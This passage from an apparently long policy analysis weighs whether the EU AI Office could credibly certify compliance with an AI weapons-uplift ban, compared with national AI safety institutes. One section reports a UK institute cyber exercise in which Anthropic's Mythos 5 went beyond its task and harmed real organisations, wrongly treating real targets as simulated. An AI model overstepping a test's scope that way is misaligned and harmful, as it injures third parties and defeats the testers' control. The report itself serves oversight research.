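1 − C(285, 50) / C(300, 50) ≈ 94%

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The international body could therefore uncover fairly small-scale falsification by repeating a sixth of the work. It would need its own access to the model and would have to ask each question several times, because a model's answers to the same question can vary. It would also need its own experts to judge whether the Office had asked the right questions.

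Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in one respect, because they can weigh plutonium and compare the result with the records. If someone takes 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb, the weight will fall short of the recorded amount. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so the records still match.

The division between civil and military uses also matters less for nuclear material than for AI. Euratom's inspections do not cover material intended for defence, but its members without nuclear weapons have promised not to make any, so inspecting their civil material covers nearly all the relevant material. The AI Act excludes military systems in all 27 member states, so an international body could confirm all of the Office's findings and still learn nothing about those systems.

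The parties signed the Euratom agreement in April 1973, and it entered into force in February 1977, more than eight years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

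## How independent the Office is from governments and companies

The Soviet Union distrusted Euratom because of the governments behind its inspectors, and a rival state could object to the AI Office for the same reason. The strength of that objection depends on whose influence is in question. A defence or intelligence ministry might want to keep a dangerous capability for itself. A member state might want to protect a company at home. AI companies want a lenient supervisor, and a foreign government might threaten the EU with tariffs over a case against one of its firms. The Office is well protected from defence ministries but much less protected from trade threats.

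### What the law guarantees

Because the Office's acts are legally acts of the Commission, its independence depends mostly on the rules for commissioners. Article 17(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to be completely independent and forbids its members to seek or take instructions from any government or other body. Article 245 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids member states to try to influence commissioners and bars commissioners from any other job while in office.

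If a commissioner breaks these duties, the Court of Justice can force them to retire or take away their pension, but only at the request of the Council or the Commission. In 2006 it found that a former commissioner, Édith Cresson, had shown favouritism in hiring an acquaintance, but let her keep her pension.

The EU's staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from anyone outside their institution, so a tester at the Office could refuse an order from a ministry in Paris. The rules do not protect officials from the Commission's own political leadership, because an instruction from the Commission President's staff comes from inside the institution. For two years after leaving, officials must also tell the Commission about any new job, and the Commission can forbid one that conflicts with its interests.

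The EU courts also protect the Office's independence unevenly, because they are better at stopping excessive harshness than excessive leniency. They can annul a fine that the Commission imposed for an improper political reason, but if the Commission does nothing, there is usually no decision to annul. The treaties allow lawsuits over a failure to act, but these have little chance where the law leaves the Commission free to decide, as the AI Act mostly does. Leniency is the greater worry for anyone relying on the Office to catch violations of a weapons ban.

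Zenner and Koomen (2026) write in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent but sets no equivalent requirement for enforcement at EU level. This is slightly overstated, because the Treaty requires the Commission as a whole to be independent. But the Treaty does not separate the officials who enforce a law from the politicians who negotiate with the countries whose companies are under investigation.

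### Defence and intelligence ministries

No defence or intelligence ministry supervises the Office. The EU has no army or weapons programme of its own, so the Office has no secret capability to protect.

The Commission isn't entirely civilian, however. It has a commissioner for defence and space, and its European Defence Fund pays for military research. Both deal with industry rather than military operations, so they give the Commission more of an interest in European defence companies than in any particular weapon.

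A ministry could still influence the Office through the experts it lends and the secret information it shares. The Commission often borrows staff from national governments, which normally keep paying their salaries. A biologist on loan from a defence ministry would have to serve the EU's interests, but would also expect to return to the ministry.

### Member-state governments

National governments nominate the commissioners and, together with the European Parliament, decide the EU budget. Their representatives also vote in a committee on the Commission's implementing rules, including those on how it may evaluate models. Approval requires a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population. The committee doesn't vote on individual cases.

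The Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, which gives governments advance notice. If the Office wanted to test a Mistral model, France's representative would probably hear of it before Mistral received a formal demand for access. Confidentiality rules forbid warning the company, but a warning given by phone would be hard to trace.

Governments have also tried to give the Office more freedom not to act. An early draft of the 2026 amendments would have required it to open proceedings over an AI system whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. The next draft only allowed it to launch an investigation, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. That draft was a negotiating text, not the final law, but letting the Office choose whether to investigate would make it easier to lobby.

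Zenner and Koomen argue that the Commission has a reason to spare national champions, because it needs governments' support for its laws and budget. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted the AI Act to leave the most general models to codes of conduct. At the time, France had a national champion in Mistral and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. But commissioners decide by majority, so a government that wanted to protect its company would have to win over commissioners from many countries with no such company.

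### AI companies and the Office's double role

AI companies don't fund the Office. Model providers pay no supervisory fees under the AI Act, as Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) notes, whereas large platforms pay them under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Providers therefore can't put pressure on the Office by threatening its income, but the Office depends on politicians for all its money.

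Companies mostly influence regulators through lobbying. The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, and the five largest US platforms had more than one meeting a day with the Commission, according to Zenner and Koomen. These figures cover all digital policy, so they are weak evidence about the Office itself. Bruegel cites a study in which American regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied them. Lobbying may affect the Commission less, but the study suggests that formal powers don't protect a supervisor from its influence.

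A more specific problem is that the Office is supposed to promote European AI as well as supervise it. Only about half of its staff work in the safety and compliance teams, while other teams work on areas such as robotics, research and helping industry adopt AI. In February 2025, the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large European computing centres for AI. If the Office found that a Mistral model gave real help with a toxin, the finding would embarrass a department that wants Mistral to succeed.

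The Office could also be biased against foreign companies. Bruegel warns that the Commission might punish foreign competitors too harshly, in the mistaken belief that this would make Europe less dependent on their technology. It adds that the AI Act's systemic risks are still vague enough to be used for political ends. A precise limit on weapons uplift would be harder to misuse in this way than the current rules.

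EU law handles such a double role much more carefully in banking. The European Central Bank (ECB) sets monetary policy for the euro and also supervises the largest banks, and the law requires it to use separate staff for the two tasks. The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024, will directly supervise 40 financial groups. Both have legal protections that the Office lacks:

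| | AI Office | ECB as bank supervisor | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on fines | The Commission | The ECB's Governing Council | AMLA's Executive Board |
| Who can remove the head | The Commission, which can reassign its officials | The Council, on the ECB's proposal and with Parliament's approval | The Council, for serious misconduct or if the chair can no longer do the job |
| Fees from supervised companies | None for models | Yes | Yes |

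Such protections seem to help only if governments respect them in practice. Bruegel reports that formally independent competition authorities rank higher for enforcement, but the benefit disappears when governments keep some political control.

### American pressure over digital rules

The commissioners who would decide on a fine for an American AI company include the one who negotiates tariffs with Washington. In November 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered a "cool steel and aluminum deal" in exchange for weaker EU technology rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). Commission Vice-President Teresa Ribera replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", as Bloomberg Government's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported the same day.

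The dispute grew worse on 23 July 2026, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the market power of the largest platforms. The next day, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced a trade investigation (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). He predicted "a substantial tariff" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". He also claimed that the EU had issued its fines without explanation, which DW called false.

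In October, POLITICO reported that the US had again refused to lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (quoted in Penfrat, 2026). In November, the US proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, but gave a different official reason, excess industrial capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*).

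Individual officials have come under pressure too. Trump threatened in August 2025 to sanction those who enforce the DSA, according to Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). In December, the US barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the law, from entering the country. A scientist at the Office who hopes to work in California one day might reasonably worry about similar treatment.

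### Whether trade talks changed any case

The best-documented delay is that of a fine over Google's advertising technology. The Commission had told Google it would announce the fine on 1 September 2025, but did not. Sources told Reuters that trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had raised questions about the decision, and that the Commission was waiting for the US to cut tariffs on European cars (Insurance Journal, 2025). MLex reported that the Commission President's team shelved the fine at the last minute. *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that senior figures outside the competition team were worried about the fine's timing and severity.

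The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine later that month, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l’UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026). It postponed a decision on breaking up the business and asked Google to propose a remedy first. Reuters' sources had expected a "modest" fine even before the delay, so there is no sign that the trade talks reduced it.

The Commission announced its DMA fine against Google about four months later than reportedly planned. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally stopped a fine planned for March 2026, according to press reports summarised in heise online's *Halt of Google fine?*. PPC Land's *EU set to hit Google with record DMA fine before summer recess* cites a separate newspaper report that the case was complete and that she wanted to avoid antagonising Trump.

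The €890 million fine was lower than the billion euros or more mentioned in the reports. Google had meanwhile offered changes to its search results, and the Commission considered some of them substantial progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). That offer, rather than a concession to pressure from Washington, could explain the lower fine and some of the delay.

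Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission delayed DMA decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats. Overall, the evidence that trade talks delayed cases is fairly strong, especially for the advertising case, where several news organisations had their own sources, though all of those sources were anonymous. The evidence that the talks softened a penalty is weak, and nobody seems to have reported that they sped up a case.

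The Commission has denied that the DMA was part of the trade talks (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Šefčovič told reporters in April 2026, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation" (Euronews, 2026). Both statements could be true even if commissioners delayed a finished decision until a better moment.

There is also circumstantial evidence about whether US pressure has influenced the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed easing the Act a week before Lutnick's visit to Brussels, and Eunews (2025) described the package as a wink at US multinationals. But European companies had also asked for simpler rules, and the amendments left the August 2026 start of enforcement against model providers in place. The Office then sent its first information requests a month after Trump announced the trade investigation. This suggests the threat didn't deter it from asking questions, though questions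 are much less provocative than a fine.

The civil society groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers thought early action was important. They argued that the credibility of the whole system depends on using penalties where appropriate, Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By early December, four months in, the Office had sent requests but the Commission had announced no fine. That is not yet much reason to doubt the Office, because a rushed fine would have hurt its credibility more than no fine.

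A case about weapons might also go differently. The US government has its own reasons to keep terrorists from getting help with a pathogen, and commissioners would take a huge political risk if they hid a finding that a model gave such help. But an order to withdraw an American company's best model could cost the company far more than a fine over search results, so the threats might be greater.

Even occasional suppression would make the Office's silence less informative. In the earlier example, with a 20% chance of a violation and an 80% chance that the Office would catch it and act, silence lowered the first figure to about 5%. If political leaders would block a quarter of the Office's cases, the chance of visible action falls to 60%, and silence lowers the probability only to about 9%:

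0.2 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 9%

### Whether distance from security ministries makes findings more believable

The argument for the Office is that it has no weapon of its own to hide. A government that secretly wants AI help with weapons has a reason to declare its own companies' models harmless, and an examiner it controls might go along. To suppress a finding by the Office, a ministry would have to influence an institution where officials from 27 countries work together, and one of them might leak it. Even a state that distrusts Europeans might accept that such a cover-up would be hard to organise.

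One reply is that distance from ministries removes only one conflict of interest, because the Commission would still be promoting European AI and negotiating over tariffs. A harsh verdict on a European model would be the easiest to believe, since it would go against the Commission's apparent interest. A favourable verdict on an American model might look like a concession to Washington, and a harsh one might look like protectionism.

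US officials already accuse the EU of targeting "the most competitive U.S. companies". In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), the US Trade Representative calculated that the EU's fines on Google add up to more than 2% of the EU budget, and cited a large state-backed loan to Airbus as evidence of this targeting. There is little reason to suspect the Commission of fining companies for money, since fines generally reduce what member states pay into the budget and don't give the Commission more to spend. It is harder to dispel the suspicion that the Commission favours European industry.

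Zhao Yongsheng, an economist in Beijing, similarly thinks the EU has used fines on American technology giants as a substitute for tariffs (冯, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). This is his own opinion, not the Chinese government's position, but a government that shared it would presumably expect similar treatment for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Another reply is that the Office may not be neutral, even if it is separate from defence ministries. Of the EU's 27 members, 23 belong to NATO, and Zenner and Koomen stress that Europe relies on American security guarantees and technology. Russia or China could therefore see a favourable finding about an American model as one ally vouching for another.

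These replies narrow the argument but don't defeat it. The Office's distance from security ministries should make it more believable on whether it is hiding a military secret. But its findings would need evidence that outsiders can check to show that it treats companies equally.

### Proposals for a separate EU agency

The EU could reduce some of these conflicts by moving enforcement out of the Commission. The European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act proposed an independent AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, according to DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency*. Lawmakers put the Office inside the Commission instead, but Article 112 of the Act requires a review by 2029 of whether the EU needs an agency.

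Bruegel uses a simple game to show how an agency could help against trade threats. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. With hypothetical numbers that fit Bruegel's assumptions, the results for the EU and the US are:

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −3, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

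If the US convincingly threatens tariffs in response to any enforcement, the EU gets −3 if it enforces the rules and 0 if it doesn't, so it gives in. But if an independent agency will enforce the rules whatever the Commission wants, the US gets −4 with tariffs and −1 without them, so its threat is no longer convincing.

The game leaves out some ways a threat could still work. A US government might impose tariffs at a loss to make its next threat more convincing, or because it wants tariffs anyway. It could also press the EU to change the law rather than drop a case. Bruegel's own examples of the Commission yielding are of this kind, so an independent enforcement agency would not have prevented them. The Commission suspended work on a digital levy in 2021 and removed sovereignty requirements from a planned cloud certification scheme in 2024.

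EU law also limits what an agency may do. Under the Court of Justice's 1958 *Meroni* ruling, the Commission cannot hand broad policy choices to an outside body. The Court relaxed this in 2014, and agencies may now have some discretion if the law sets precise conditions and courts can review their decisions. Bruegel thinks an AI agency would face relatively little legal risk because the AI Act is mainly product regulation. But it advises against creating one for now, because the rules are still changing and the Commission would lose experts it needs to draft them. It recommends creating an agency for the Digital Services Act first.

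Zenner and Koomen want to move faster by turning the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU funding programmes, into an enforcement agency for large platforms and AI model providers during the 2028–2034 budget period. This would avoid creating a new body. But the Commission appoints the directors of its executive agencies and supervises their work, so the agency would gain little independence unless lawmakers changed that. Full independence would come only with a later treaty reform. National governments and the Commission have long resisted giving up such powers, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*.

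For a weapons ban, a smaller change might be enough. An independent agency could test models against an agreed limit and publish the results, while the Commission kept the power to fine companies and withdraw models. Bruegel counts testing and inspection among the more technical powers, which are the easiest to delegate under *Meroni*. Commissioners could still delay a penalty during trade talks, but the test results would be public. AMLA needs about four years from its founding to become fully operational, so an agency approved in 2029 would probably not be ready before 2033.

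## The Office compared with national institutes

A separate EU agency is years away at best, but several governments already have institutes that test advanced models. The best-known institute, in the UK, belongs to a science department, and the French and German ones belong only partly to security ministries. Yet people who argue for the Office as a neutral certifier tend to assume that these institutes belong to security ministries.

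### France, Germany and Spain

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory and an INESIA member, two bodies lead the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, and the Directorate General for Enterprise. Indiplomacy places the secretariat under the Prime Minister's office, not the defence ministry. The directorate is part of the economy ministry and promotes French business. A suspicious foreign government could therefore accuse INESIA of protecting military secrets or French companies.

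The other members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, from language processing to robotics, so INESIA has plenty of general testing experience. But checking that a robot works reliably is very different from checking whether a chatbot can help someone make a pathogen, and none of the four members specialises in biological or chemical weapons. The defence secretariat could presumably find such specialists.

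Germany's National Security Council, which the Chancellor chairs, decided in June 2026 to set up an AI safety institute, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August, as Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) reports. For now it is a "virtual" body that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers cybersecurity, and the Federal Network Agency covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin. The digital and interior ministries are both involved, so the institute is only partly under a security ministry.

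In this first phase, the German institute is concentrating on cyber risks and, increasingly, loss of control. That would make it useful for checking compliance with a ban on help with cyberattacks, but much less useful for a ban on help with biological weapons. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, describes the German institute's mandate as purely non-regulatory and separate from the AI Office's enforcement work. The German institute's permanent legal form has not yet been decided.

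Spain's AESIA monitors the safe deployment of AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. That role seems closer to supervising a market than to testing the most advanced models.

### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Decoder reports that by April 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff, well over twice as many as the Office's safety team, and had tested at least 16 models. Unlike the Office, it can pay more than the usual public-sector rates.

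The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results that embarrass both the companies and itself. In July 2026, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off the cyber-misuse safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed this on 4 August and no longer enables internet access by default.

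Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations for the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The team found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

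Anthropic published its own account on the same day, so outsiders can compare the two. Together they are better evidence than either alone, and better than anything the Office has yet produced on a model. The incident is also a warning for the Office, because a proper test of weapons uplift or hacking ability would also need a model without safeguards. If the Office's contractors contained it badly, the test could cause the harm that a ban is meant to prevent.

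### Who could examine Mythos

The UK institute's access has always depended on the companies' consent. The first large test of what access European authorities could get by consent came in early April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic thought a public release too dangerous, so it gave the model to 12 large American technology companies and 40 other organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

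The UK institute tested the model before this limited release and published its results within about a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute said it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

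EU countries had far less access. The Decoder reports that POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about the model, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. Those talks gave BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not answer when asked whether it had access to the model.

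Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told POLITICO that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not put Mythos on the market. The Commission's broad reading of internal use might have brought it under the Act anyway, but this made no difference in April because the Office could not yet compel access to any model.

On 6 May, the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament committee that talks with Anthropic had not produced access. Anthropic had recently declined a meeting with members of the Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Office had its enforcement powers in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

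In the second week of May, George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led OpenAI's discussions with the EU, wrote to the Commission to offer a new model with similar abilities. He said OpenAI was also contacting member states. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI had already shared the model. LaCasse's article, despite its headline, describes an offer and continuing talks. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, an article from the same month, reports that OpenAI was already sharing the model, ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, with the Office, businesses and governments.

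In late May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to negotiate with Anthropic. By 1 June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but the two sides had not agreed on terms. One unresolved issue was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model (Dubois and Murgia, 2026, *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*). At the time, the UK government was the only one outside the United States known to have examined Mythos.

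In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including the network company Cisco, kept the older Preview, but ENISA lost access.

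At that point, ENISA more likely lost the prospect of access to Mythos than access it already had. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that had already received the model, but that is hard to reconcile with the unfinished negotiations of 1 June and with later reports that ENISA first got Mythos 5 in September.

The US later lifted the restrictions. On 10 September, three months after Mythos 5 was released to selected partners, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reported that the talks had been about how far ENISA could use the model, and ENISA still had no access to the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

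Surprisingly, the UK institute also had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did have access. The Next Web repeats the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute until after launch. That seems too broad, because by April the institute had tested 16 models and had seen only three of them before launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, makes the narrower claim that this was a first for Anthropic's models.

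| Model | UK institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested it before the limited release | Had an offer of Mythos by 1 June, but no agreed terms |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Tested it in July without the usual cyber safeguards | Began testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | No access before release | No access by 10 September |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Tested it before release | Had access by 10 September |

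Anthropic has not explained its decision to withhold the model. British officials suspect a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. The institute may also have lost some goodwill with its critical report of 4 August, but the only evidence for this is the timing, and the two organisations published their follow-up studies together in October. The British government pointed out that OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Anthropic's decision may be an isolated one.

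Even so, the episode counts against the popular view, put forward by The Decoder in April, that the EU's problem was the lack of an examiner with the UK institute's technical skill and contacts. Those surely help, but the institute still had both in September. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that a body relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

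### What changed after 2 August

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 within 39 days of the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen had told the Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary". The timing and this statement suggest that the powers helped ENISA get access, but they don't prove it.

The evidence that the Office's powers secured access to Mythos is weak. Anthropic had offered access two months before the powers took effect, and the American restrictions explain at least part of the delay. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and mentioned no formal demand. The approaching deadline may have made Anthropic more willing to offer access, but a company that wanted European customers had other reasons to do so.

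ENISA's access is also no substitute for an evaluation by the Office, because ENISA wants to know which European systems are vulnerable, while the Office would have to find out whether Anthropic had assessed and reduced the risk.

The Office's powers could matter more next time. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing it on the market, even if the supply is free. If so, lending a model to European partners strengthens the Office's claim to examine it, which gives developers that want to avoid the Office a reason to share nothing with Europe.

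The American order is more worrying for a certifier. If it had still been in force after 2 August, the Commission could have demanded access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic would have had to choose between a European fine and breaking US law. The Commission's harshest measure, withdrawing the model from the EU market, would only have repeated what the US government had already done. A host state could issue a similar order to hide a dangerous capability, and the EU's legal powers would not overcome it.

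### The study of twenty jurisdictions

The Mythos episode concerns one company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, from August 2026, covers more broadly what public bodies may legally do in 19 countries and the EU. It leaves out the United States and China, and none of the jurisdictions it covers is home to a developer at the very top of the field.

Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. They kept 101 documents and recorded 382 provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. They noted who had to do what and how binding each duty was. If a search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

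Only six of the 136 provisions on evaluation are in binding law. Two of those six, Article 55 of the AI Act and a South Korean provision, apply to model developers. This contradicts the abstract, which states that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate. Ninety provisions allow or require an organisation to assess itself. Of the documents in the collection, only the EU's Code of Practice and the UK institute's description of its methods mention tests of human uplift.

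Eleven jurisdictions have a body for evaluating AI, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds. The study groups the UK, Japan and Canada as jurisdictions where the state does the testing and companies take part by agreement. The UK institute has no statutory mandate, so it can publish a finding but cannot make a company change its model. Japan's and France's institutes also lack enforcement powers. A separate passage on Japan describes the Chief AI Officer, who reports to a ministry without power over providers. This officer is not part of Japan's safety institute, so the passage does not describe the institute's powers.

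The study also found that the strictest bans are often the least policed. Of 39 absolute prohibitions, 27 specify no means of detecting a breach. A treaty that banned weapons assistance but left enforcement to each state would probably repeat this pattern.

These results favour the EU partly because the study's definitions draw on the AI Act, as the study acknowledges. The study also records a body's formal powers, not whether it has the staff or budget to use them. The Office has much stronger formal powers than the UK institute, but by September 2026 the UK institute had tested Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, while the Office had announced no evaluation of any model.

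### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

| | AI Office | UK institute | INESIA (France) | German institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Can demand information and access | None | None | None |
| Access obtained | Offer of ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber; no formal evaluation announced | At least 16 models by April 2026 | None known for Mythos by June 2026 | BSI discussed Mythos in April 2026 but could not test it |
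| Weapons expertise | Own staff for cyber, mainly contractors for CBRN | Own cyber and uplift tests | Cyber, with possible links to defence specialists | Cyber first |
| Classified information | Depends on member states | Depends on its own government | Probably through the defence secretariat | Probably through the interior ministry |
| Distance from security ministries | Outside them | In a science department | Defence and security secretariat is joint leader | Interior ministry is involved |
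| Distance from a home developer | Moderate: also promotes European AI | Moderate: Google DeepMind is in London | Small: joint leader promotes French industry, including Mistral | Fairly large: no leading developer |
| Sanctions | Fines, restriction, withdrawal | None | None | None |
| Publication | No general duty for models | Publishes results, including unwelcome ones | No known duty | No known duty |

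France has a conflict of interest over Mistral, but it may matter less for a weapons ban than it seems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* puts Mistral's models below 10^26 operations of training compute, the threshold for a "frontier" model in a Californian law. American models are more likely to be the first to give serious help with a weapon, and France has no reason to protect them. The conflict would quickly matter more if Mistral caught up or if someone built a dangerous specialised model in France.

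The US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the same problem on a much larger scale, because most of the leading developers are American. It also seems to have the most secure access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks the UK institute has more overall capacity, according to The Next Web. But if access depends on nationality, as it did with Mythos 5.1, the US institute may be the only one that sees a new model in time, even if it is less capable.

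### Whom a supranational certifier would convince

Whether the Office would be more credible than a national institute depends on how an audience weighs competence against honesty. Suppose a developer is violating a ban. An examiner could wrongly clear it by missing the violation or by finding it and keeping quiet. If m is the chance of missing the violation and s the chance of suppressing it once found, the chance of false reassurance is:

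m + (1 − m) × s

Say the Office would miss half of all violations and suppress a tenth of those it found. These numbers are hypothetical, but they reflect its small team and its distance from security ministries. It would then give false reassurance 55% of the time. A more skilled national institute that missed only a fifth of violations would do equally badly if its government suppressed about 44% of the ones it found:

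0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44 ≈ 0.55

An audience should trust the institute over the Office only if it thinks suppression is rarer than this.

The Office is probably the better certifier for other EU states. Germany or Poland might doubt INESIA's verdict on Mistral, but each has a representative on the AI Board and can take the Commission to court. Many member states have no strong institute of their own and cannot repeat another country's tests, so they have little choice but to rely on the Office. Their defence ministries are probably an exception, because a ministry that already exchanges intelligence with France or Germany may trust a confidential warning from that country more than a public finding from the Office.

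Allies outside the EU have less reason to prefer the Office. The UK, Japan and the United States are used to working with one another's security services, so they would probably set s fairly low for each other's institutes and care more about technical skill. The UK institute's published tests put it clearly ahead on skill. For a European model, though, the UK or Japan might still prefer the Office to INESIA, for the same reason as Germany.

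Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A network of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, the UK institute's good relations with companies may not protect it indefinitely, and the AI Office will be even less welcome because it can also fine those companies.

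Rivals such as China and Russia would probably assume that any Western institute would suppress many violations, but the Office should have an advantage over national institutes. A Chinese official would be more suspicious of results from Germany's institute, which a National Security Council decided to found, or from France's, which a defence secretariat heads. Even so, if a rival thought the Office would suppress 80% of violations, the Office would give false reassurance 90% of the time on the figures above, and its favourable report would be worth almost nothing. For rivals, the choice of examiner probably matters less than being able to repeat the test.

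The claim that a supranational certifier is more credible than a national one is strongest inside the EU, mainly for European models, and weakest among allies. Among rivals, the claim is true, but the added credibility makes little difference.

### Sharing the work

Since the Office has the legal powers and national institutes have better access to classified information, they could divide the work. National specialists with security clearances would check the Office's test questions for gaps. The Office would then demand access to the model and run the tests, and the Commission would base any order or fine on the unclassified results.

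The German institute's supporters seem open to something like this. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, wants the institute to coordinate closely with the AI Office and foreign counterparts, build on the British and American institutes' evaluation work, and contribute to shared safety benchmarks. Bitkom's members have an interest in facing one set of tests instead of several, but that doesn't make coordination a bad idea.

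Companies may be the first to object if BSI's testers pass every worrying result to the Office. A developer might stop inviting the testers, and both bodies would learn less. The German institute's non-regulatory mandate offers some protection against this. A rule could strengthen that protection by letting institutes share methods and test questions freely, but findings about a particular model only when they point to a serious and immediate danger. The Office would then have to find lesser violations itself.

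Secret advice also makes the Office less neutral. A rival state that valued the Office's distance from defence ministries would find its tests less reassuring if French or German security officials had helped choose the questions. The Office could ask specialists from several countries to review the same test separately and publish how many had approved it. It could also keep French specialists out of tests of Mistral's models. Neither precaution would help if several governments shared an interest in leaving a capability untested, such as a hacking technique that their intelligence services all used.

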